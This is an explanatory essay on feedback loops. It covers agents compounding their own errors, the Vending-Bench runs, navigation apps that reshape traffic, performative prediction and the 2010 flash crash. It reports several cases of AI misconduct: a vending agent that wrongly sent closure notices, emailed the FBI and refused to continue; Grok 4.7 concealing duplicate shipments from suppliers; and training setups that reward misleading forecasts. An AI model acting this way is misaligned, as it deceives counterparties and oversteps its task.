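In this game the mistake lasts only until the box is open. Ortega and colleagues also describe a noisier game in which the mistake can persist despite evidence against it. A slot machine has five arms, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitating model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

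If the model counts its own choice of arm 3 as evidence, it treats that choice as six times as likely when arm 3 is the best arm (0.6 against 0.1). The missing payout is a third as likely when arm 3 is the best arm (0.25 against 0.75). Together, the choice and the missing payout double the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, and its probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent even though the arm did not pay out. If the model treats the choice as a causal intervention, only the missing payout counts as evidence, and the probability falls to 8 per cent.

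Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method. The model that counted its choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs. In one, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five rounds. The model that treated its choices as causal interventions found the best arm in all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it occurs. The models also stuck to one arm more than the stated 60 per cent would normally produce.

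### The hidden cause and the remedy

The mistake requires a hidden cause that influences both the expert's action and the outcome but is missing from the model's observations. If the boxes were transparent, the model's choice would add no information to its observations, and the two calculations would agree. They nearly agree whenever the observations are rich enough to identify the task, so Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings.

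An agent can treat its own action as evidence of what the action caused, but not of what was already true. If opening a box put the prize in it, the agent could infer where the prize was from its choice of box. Similarly, a coding agent can infer that a file exists from its own successful command to write it, but it cannot infer that a bug was in the parser from its decision to edit the parser.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which learn from text by writers who often knew things they did not state. An engineer who writes that the fault is in the parser has usually checked. A model can write the same sentence as a guess and then read it in its context, where it looks like the engineer's. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food chatbot that offers cheeseburgers, agrees when the customer says the menu is tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. Ortega and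 colleagues did not test whether real language models behave this way.

In the equations, the remedy is to leave the probability of the model's own actions out of the update. A neural network trained on sequences has no such term to delete, so Ortega and colleagues change the training instead, using a method they call "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction, and the game continues from that action. The expert reveals the right choice only after that. The training penalty is −log of the probability the model gave the expert's choice, whatever action the model took. Over many games, the model's own guesses have no connection with where the prize is, so it learns to ignore them.

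The method needs an expert on hand to respond to situations the model has created, which recordings cannot do. When the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize in a different place. Adding more recordings would not solve this, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem, because the usual methods treat an agent's actions as choices rather than evidence, and because the agent meets the consequences of its own mistakes during training. Developers now train most agents partly with reinforcement learning, which may weaken the effect, though experiments are needed to show by how much.

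### Errors planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. In their task, the prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They designed the task to provide both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (the words' numbers), so that any failure would come from carrying out the steps.

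All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent on every turn, that would have taken 69 turns, since 0.99⁶⁹ is just under a half. Accuracy on individual turns was therefore falling as the task went on.

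A longer context alone could explain this. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake in the total was not counted again. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, although the history stayed the same length. They call this effect of errors "self-conditioning".

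In the running-total task, the model can see the whole dictionary, so there is no hidden prize. Sinha and colleagues suggest that wrong sums lead to more wrong sums because a language model learns to produce the likeliest continuation of a text, and a column of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. They compare this to a drift toward a personality that makes errors. If they are right, the task would resemble the prize-or-frog game, because the writer's reliability would be the hidden cause and the model's own mistakes would be evidence about it. The experiment cannot show whether the two share a mechanism.

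The feedback can be written as a sum. Suppose that the chance of an error is 1 per cent with a clean record, plus 0.9 times the share of errors already in the record. In a long run the share of errors, e, settles where

e = 0.01 + 0.9 × e

which gives e = 0.1, or 10 per cent. The cruise control in the earlier example cut the effect of a hill to a tenth. Here the same arithmetic with the opposite sign multiplies a small error rate by ten. If the record mattered less, with 0.5 in place of 0.9, the error rate would only double. Nobody has measured this number for a working agent.

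### What reduces the effect

Larger models handled long histories better. Given a correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But they still lost accuracy as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the history.

Reasoning before each answer made the largest difference. With their reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models had the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer in it was wrong. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier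 answers.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far longer calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six when they had to answer directly.

Telling a model to check itself helped less. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. The Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

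When Gemma3-12B could see only its most recent turns, accuracy rose as the window shrank. Dropping older turns suits a running total because the last total contains everything that matters from the past, but an agent repairing software may need a fact from 80 steps ago. *LEAD* (2026), which also used long series of simple steps, found that splitting the task so that the model handled each step in isolation improved reliability more than limiting the length of the context.

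Majority voting gave Gemma3-12B only a small improvement. On each turn, Sinha and colleagues sampled several direct answers, using as many tokens in total as a written-out solution would, and kept the most common one. With voting, the model still did not match a larger model, and it did much worse than when it wrote out its steps. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from one answer to the next, but all the answers on a turn follow the same record. If that record leads most of them to the same mistake, voting will not remove it.

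### Evidence from newer models

The finding about reasoning comes only from Qwen3, a family of models from 2025. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests the same models, so it does not show whether the result holds for newer ones. Its measurements are finer, because it scores the parts of each step separately and compares inserted records with irrelevant text.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes somewhat newer models and uses a different test. Each model attempted each spatial reasoning problem 50 times, with and without two of its own wrong answers in the earlier turns. If the wrong answers lowered accuracy evenly, each model's easiest problems would remain its easiest, and the rank correlation between the two conditions would be close to 1. It was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem with a clean history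 therefore barely predicted its accuracy on that problem after errors. These correlations do not measure how far accuracy fell.

An error inside a model's current reasoning is often harmless. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a model's written reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, then made it continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 per cent of cases, corrected the error openly in 27 per cent and went on to a wrong answer in 28 per cent. A simpler method of classifying the results put the last figure at 43 per cent. The experiment tested a single error, whereas the histories in the running-total task could contain a hundred.

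The strongest recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code had fallen by 13 steps to about a fifth of their levels on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less when it ran in the Codex harness.

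Self-conditioning is not needed to explain a fall of that size. Losing 13 per cent of the score at each of twelve further steps would produce it, with no step harder than the one before. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should first predict the success rate of the whole task from the success rates of its stages tested separately, and then calculate

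horizon residual = log(predicted success / actual success)

A residual of zero means that ordinary errors, added up over more stages, account for the failures. If the residual is positive, the full run went worse than its stages predicted, and finding out why requires a further experiment, such as planting errors.

The evidence is weaker for agents in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated an earlier mistake until the run failed. They judged that this happened in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a simulated household). An agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on self-conditioning among these failures than to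 a measurement of it.

### A vending machine over many months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a long job made of easy parts. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It ordered stock by email, set prices and directed a second agent that filled the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the job. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went wrong and rarely recovered.

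Many of these failures started from the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. The goods would not arrive until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting until the next day would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and sent closure notices. It then saw that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, which showed that the business was still open. The agent treated the fee as theft and emailed the FBI. The harness repeatedly sent a standard message telling it to continue. The agent replied that there was no business to continue, and the run ended about 700 messages later without a sale. The agent received feedback throughout, but interpreted it based on a conclusion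 it had written into the record itself.

In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it was moving to the next day without calling the tool that advances the day, and it continued for about 1,300 messages. Each message added another example of the wrong format to its context.

Recovery was possible but slow. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread the date of an email, realized that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and began selling.

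These runs resemble self-conditioning, but Backlund and Petersson did not replace any records to test for it. They did examine whether a full context caused the failures. Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini agents did worse with larger memories, as expected if old entries do harm, though a longer context can also be harder to use for other reasons.

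The newest models mostly avoid such breakdowns. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' follow-up to the test Backlund and Petersson built there, simulates a year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The table gives the average balance at the end of the year, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after one year |
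|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline. The models have improved, but the second version of the benchmark also gives agents proper notes and reminders. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the benchmark by a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The top models keep working to the end, so their shortfall probably comes from what they pay suppliers and how they price their goods.

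An agent's notes help it stay consistent over a year and thousands of messages, but they also carry forward bad decisions, including misconduct. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments from its suppliers and recorded the concealment in its notes as a policy.

### Which errors the loop corrects

Coding agents often recover when the environment reports an error plainly, as with the recursion message in the Django repair and the compiler errors in the ABAP tests. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such recovery part of the score in a survival game. It records whether an agent finds another site after the game rejects the first, gathers the missing materials after failing to craft an item, and wins a later fight after a defeat. Leading models differed widely in how well they recovered.

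The slot machine game helps explain why a plain error message can correct an agent when a poor result does not. In that game, pulling an arm multiplied the odds in its favour by 6, and a missing payout divided them by only 3. If the best arm instead paid out 99 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent, a missing payout would divide the odds by 99. That would outweigh the 6 even in a model that wrongly counts its own choice as evidence. But one clear failure may not be enough if the agent acts several times before it sees a result. Three pulls of the same arm, for example, would multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which is more than a single missing payout could reverse.

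A small model can become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, even when the error message is clear. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on tool calls that had just failed. One with 360 million parameters gave the failed call a 9 per cent probability among a set of candidate actions before seeing it fail, and 86 per cent afterwards. The failed call was now in the context, and its presence there apparently influenced the model more than the error message beside it.

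The loop tends to preserve errors that produce no distinctive observation. In the running-total task, the model never receives a signal that a sum is wrong. Asking it to look again is a poor substitute for that signal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists among the field's important findings that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without information from outside the model. The vending agents did receive an error, but it showed only that the goods were missing, not that the agents were early, and each agent supplied its own explanation.

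A person who tells an agent that it is wrong adds one entry to a record that may contain dozens to the contrary. Clearly explaining what is wrong and why may be enough, particularly for a model that reasons before it acts. If it isn't, the person can edit the record or restart the agent with a clean one, as Sinha and colleagues did when they gave models a corrected history. This discards what the agent has learned, including which attempts have already failed, so the agent may repeat them.

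Neither method undoes effects outside the context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Sending a message normally returns the same confirmation whoever receives it, so nothing in the loop would have prompted the agent to correct the mistake. A person reading the record could have spotted the wrong name, but they would have had to do so before the message went out, and the run included 97 other actions.

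## Route advice that changes the traffic it predicts

A system that only gives advice could not have sent that message by itself, because a person would have had to press the button. Holden Karnofsky based an argument about AI safety on this difference in his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute for assuming that advanced AI would be built as agents. His alternative was a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

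Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would most increase some quantity P, given an existing set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes A. In most software, calculation and execution are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the execution. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a deceptive summary, because the tool is not instructed to maximise P. Some critics objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes D as fixed and can openly recommend collecting more.

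In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools, but also disputes the example of route advice. People ask for directions because they plan to drive, so many drivers follow the advice and change the traffic.

Each description fits a different scale. For one driver on one trip, Google Maps gives advice and D is fixed. Across a city, drivers who follow the advice change the traffic, the new traffic enters D, and the next advice depends on it, so the drivers are part of a feedback path.

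### Two roads and a thousand drivers

Suppose 1,000 people drive to work each morning by one of two roads, and each road takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. An app recommends whichever road was faster the day before. On the first morning, 600 drivers take road A and 400 take road B. From then on, everyone follows the app.

| Morning | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Advice for the next day |
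|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16 | 14 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | A |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 10 | B |

All 1,000 drivers now switch roads every day, and each trip takes 20 minutes. The advice correctly identifies the road that was faster yesterday, but that road is slower today because everyone follows the advice. Even the best possible average, 15 minutes, is only 12 seconds shorter than the first morning's average of 15.2 minutes.

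If only 100 of the 600 drivers on road A had switched, each road would have carried 500 drivers, both would have taken 15 minutes, and nobody would have had a reason to switch.

The earlier rule for a simple controller covers the cases in between. Let k be the number of drivers who leave the slower road for each minute of difference between the two. If one road carries x drivers more than its fair share of 500, the difference is x/50 minutes, so

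x(t+1) = x(t) − (k/50) × x(t)

The gain is k/50, and the imbalance dies out only if the gain is below 2, so k must be below 100. At k = 50 the roads balance in one step. If the app's data are one day older, the limit on k falls to 50, and k = 50 now produces swings that never fade. The app's calculation is the same in all these cases, and the outcome depends on how many people follow its advice and how old its data are.

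Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found the same pattern in a model with a continuous stream of cars entering two identical roads. When drivers had recent information, a small imbalance between the roads faded. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grew until both roads jammed, even though they could have carried that volume of traffic. Averaging the reported conditions over a longer period prevented some of these jams. In a simulated grid of streets, informing only some drivers while the others chose at random also prevented some jams. Both remedies did harm when the information was nearly current, because they kept drivers from reacting to real differences. With a long enough delay, the grid could carry more traffic when every driver chose at random than when every driver used the app.

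Such swings can occur even when drivers see current conditions. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) proved that traffic on two congested parallel roads can oscillate indefinitely because queues take time to drain. If road A has the longer queue, drivers shift toward B until the queues are equal. The share of drivers choosing B peaks at that moment, so B's queue keeps growing and drivers start shifting back toward A. In free-flowing traffic, the model's oscillations die out. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose slowing drivers' reactions, for instance by changing how often the app updates its suggestions. Their model was consistent with traffic densities on two Californian freeways on one day in March 2020, but those data cannot show whether apps caused the variation.

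### Forecasts that shift their own data

A navigation service can also learn from records of past traffic, which adds a slower loop. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome that it predicts. Where Karnofsky's tool has a fixed data set D, they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Developers who notice that the data have shifted usually retrain, which gives

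θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is at a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it brings about.

Forecasting a traffic jam tends to make it less likely, because drivers who see the warning avoid the road. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate among some very risky borrowers is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the bank's forecast. A forecast of 60 per cent leads to a default rate of 72 per cent. Retraining raises the forecast to 72 and the default rate to 74.4, and with further retraining both converge on 75. The forecast then matches the bank's records, although the bank's own interest rates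 caused 15 of the 75 percentage points.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The learner uses the slope of the loss to decide which way to adjust the model, and β limits how fast that slope can change as the data or the model changes. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast scored by its squared error, β and γ are equal, so for retraining to converge, the outcome must move by less than the forecast did. In the bank example it moves by a fifth as much, and retraining converges quickly.

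If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Much the same happens on the two roads when everyone obeys the app, because a tiny difference in reported times moves all 1,000 drivers.

A stable point can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error of any model. Traffic can also be bad when forecasts are accurate. Suppose that each of two routes to a city crosses one bridge, which takes n/50 minutes for n drivers, and follows a motorway for 21 minutes. With 500 drivers on each route, the trip takes 31 minutes. An app then finds a very short back street that links the bridges, so that drivers can cross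 both and skip the motorway. Once all 1,000 do so, each bridge takes 20 minutes and the trip takes 40. No driver can save time by switching alone, because a route with a motorway would now take 41. This is Braess's paradox, which Gwern mentions as a possible result of finding the best route for each driver separately.

The theory also makes Karnofsky's claim about deception more precise. Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given, much as Karnofsky's tool does, but a learner that took its own influence into account would act differently. In the bank example, Perdomo and colleagues' formula for the lowest error gives a forecast of 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent of the borrowers would then default. The exaggerated forecast pushes more borrowers into default, which makes them easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. Training a model on the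 consequences of its own forecasts can therefore reward misleading forecasts, even if the model only displays a number.

### Changing the advice in ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google tested how its route advice affects real traffic in ten large US cities. The researchers picked about 100 often congested road segments in each city. For six months, Google Maps switched between its usual method and one that steered trips away from those segments, onto routes with similar travel times. The method changed for the whole city at once, from one day to another. If only half of the drivers on a given day had received the new advice, the other half would also have driven on emptier roads, and comparing the two groups' trips would have missed part of the effect.

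The new method changed the recommendation for less than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars. The effect is small, but it establishes the causal link on which Gwern's objection depends, because changing the advice changed the traffic for both users and non-users of the app.

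Because the experiment compared two kinds of advice, it cannot show whether a city would be better off with no navigation apps. Simulation results are mixed. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimated that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time during the Covid-19 pandemic, when traffic was lighter. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which simulated the routes of four services, also found lower carbon emissions in light traffic. In heavy traffic, the reduction in emissions shrank as more drivers used the services, and could become an increase.

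The ten-city experiment also shows that drivers can tell little from the display about what kind of system is suggesting their route. On the treatment days, Google Maps ranked routes partly by their effect on other people's traffic. Google had chosen the segments in advance, so this part of the advice did not respond to the results. If the service updated its list of segments from the speeds it measured, it would control a city's traffic in a closed loop, but each driver would still see only a suggested route.

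### What drivers add to the loop

The two roads balance in the example because 500 of the 600 drivers on the slower one ignore the advice. Some may not have opened the app, and others may prefer the scenery or not care about two minutes. This variety keeps the gain low. Slow habits also help, because if drivers take a week to change their route, few of them switch on any one morning. But drivers who act promptly on old information make the swings worse.

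Drivers can also refuse advice because they have information that the app lacks. The commuters in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) used the navigation app Waze mainly on familiar routes where they had met congestion before. One driver noticed from watching the road that the car's built-in system had started to give incorrect directions, but replaced them with advice from another system, Waze.

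People outside the car also have knowledge relevant to the route. In France, critics told AlgorithmWatch, for *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, that Waze classifies roads differently from the authorities there. As a result, it can send heavy traffic down streets that lead to schools or hospitals. Only the driver can refuse the route, and the driver may not know that the street is unsuitable. Residents who do know can intervene only by persuading the company or the town to change something, which takes far longer than a trip.

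### How often people go along with advice

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. Reliance on a traffic app can destabilize shared roads even when each report is correct, because it raises the gain, k. If k rises from 50 to 150 as people come to depend on the app, traffic on the two roads no longer balances in one step but swings between them by growing amounts until every driver takes part.

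People sometimes reject an AI system's advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, but they were poor at choosing when to do so. The advice was right three-quarters of the time, and they rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to a correct answer, they would have been right in only 64 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent if they had always accepted the advice. Interfaces that gave more information made participants follow the advice more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Refusals like these would still reduce the swings between two roads, because even random choices spread the traffic, but they are a weak safeguard against a wrong diagnosis.

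People judge advice better when they find out afterwards what was true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to side with the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and with the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, participants sided with the reliable model 38 per cent of the time and with the unreliable one 48 per cent.

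Gwern expects people to check a tool less as they come to trust it, and eventually to lose the skill to correct it, as drivers who follow satellite navigation might. Jones and colleagues found that reliance was already high at the beginning and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. Five conversations are too few to test what years of use would do, but these results suggest that people can fail to check a tool even before it has a good record.

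Drivers get only part of the feedback that helped in this experiment. They learn how long their own trip took but not how long the other road would have taken. On the second morning in the example, everyone spends 20 minutes on road B while road A is empty, but to a driver on B this looks like ordinary heavy traffic.

Incentives also affect how readily people question advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants gave more answers, got more of them wrong and felt more confident. They overrode the advice more often when they were paid for accuracy, so they had already been able to judge for themselves. Much of the effect remained, perhaps because the sums were small. Drivers have some reason to check whether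 a route is slow, because they lose time if it is. They have less reason to check whether it takes them past a school, because most of the harm falls on other people.

A chatbot's advice can form a loop with a single user. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people who had talked with an AI system for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice about relationships can make people less inclined to act for others' benefit. Neither result shows a full loop, which would also require the user to return and report what happened. For example, someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may go back to the same chatbot and describe how the quarrel has grown. Google Maps can compare reports from many drivers, but the chatbot has only this user's account, and the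 user may not mention that its earlier advice made things worse.

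## The 2010 flash crash: a trading program that reacted to its own sales

Trading programs can react within thousandths of a second, whereas drivers take minutes or days to react to a change in traffic. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, note that no economic or political news could explain such a brief fall.

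A joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the crash to one large sale in an unsettled market. The report was released on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A mutual fund company, which later studies identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares, so a fund that has sold E-minis gains on them when those shares fall.

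The company left the selling to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended this as a legitimate way to adapt a large order to the market, since a busy market can normally absorb more. But the volume the program measured included its own sales and any trades they set off. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the report's release, describes the result as a positive feedback loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling.

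The table gives the sequence in New York time. Most of it comes from the joint report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The time the steep fall began and the Accenture prices come from Aldrich and colleagues. The program's finishing time follows from CME Group's statement that the sale took about twenty minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
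| About 2:42 | The E-mini, which has been falling all day, begins to drop steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini; the program has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| About 2:52 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

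### A toy model of the selling rate

A toy model with invented numbers shows when such a rule runs away. Let V0 be the number of contracts that people would trade each minute without the program. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in all, counting the sale itself. Then

V(t+1) = V0 + m × 0.09 × V(t)

If volume settles, V(t+1) equals V(t), which gives

V = V0 / (1 − 0.09m)

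At m = 5, volume settles at 1.8 times its normal level. Once m exceeds about 11, each minute's increase in volume is larger than the last and there is no level at which it settles. With a normal volume of 10,000 contracts a minute, the two cases look like this:

| Minute | Volume at m = 5 | Volume at m = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 16,525 | 32,464 |
| 3 | 17,436 | 45,061 |
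| 4 | 17,846 | 58,666 |

At a fixed rate of 900 contracts a minute, selling 75,000 would take 83 minutes. In the model, it takes 47 minutes at m = 5 and only 11 at m = 12, when the runaway ends because the program has nothing left to sell. Excluding the program's own sales from its volume measurement would barely help, because the program would still count the trades that other people made in response. The limit on m would rise only from about 11 to about 12.

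The model contains no prices. Fast selling lowers the price only if too few people are willing to buy. Trading volume is a poor measure of how many are willing, because traders can resell the same few contracts many times.

### How the same contracts changed hands

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, with a code for each account. They identified the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and called the most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Over the four days, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. If they bought more than that from the program, they had to sell the excess to other traders.

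The joint report calls this rapid passing of contracts between fast traders a "hot potato" effect. It did not require any of their programs to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the fast traders' purchases and sales with price movements second by second. During the crash, just as on the three earlier days, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. The slower Market Makers normally did the opposite, which steadies a price, but their pattern changed during the crash.

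Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation to test whether such behaviour could cause a crash. Two fast traders follow the same rule. If the price has fallen by at least two of its smallest steps over two periods, the trader sells to everyone offering the best price and then posts new offers one step lower. If the price has risen by that much, the trader does the reverse. A third agent represents all other traders and trades at random. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for about 17 simulated minutes per run, and counted a crash whenever the price moved by more than 5 per cent in either direction within a minute. They then repeated the runs with the third agent biased toward selling, to represent the mutual fund.

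| Chance that the ordinary trader acts in a given period | Runs with a crash, balanced trading | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 1% | 97 | 99 |

In the simulation, crashes became common as ordinary traders withdrew, and extra selling made them even more common. The researchers built the fast traders to follow price movements, so the simulation shows only that such a rule is enough to cause a crash. It also leaves out the 9 per cent rule, since the extra selling does not depend on volume. Its crashes come from a separate feedback path, in which a falling price leads to sales that lower the price again. The real market may have had both feedback paths.

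### Rival explanations

The exchange, CME Group, rejected the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the program made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because one sale can lead to many others. If the program sells a contract once and other traders resell it nineteen times, the program has made 5 per cent of the sales but set off all of them. Its share would also drop below 9 per cent whenever volume was growing quickly, because it aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume.

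CME Group also objected that the program made more than half of its sales while prices were rising, and this objection is harder to answer. The joint report's figures are consistent with it, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained unsold when trading paused. The program sold roughly 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause and, if it finished at about 2:52, some 6,000 a minute afterwards. If fast selling by this program were enough to push the market down, prices should have fallen further in the second period.

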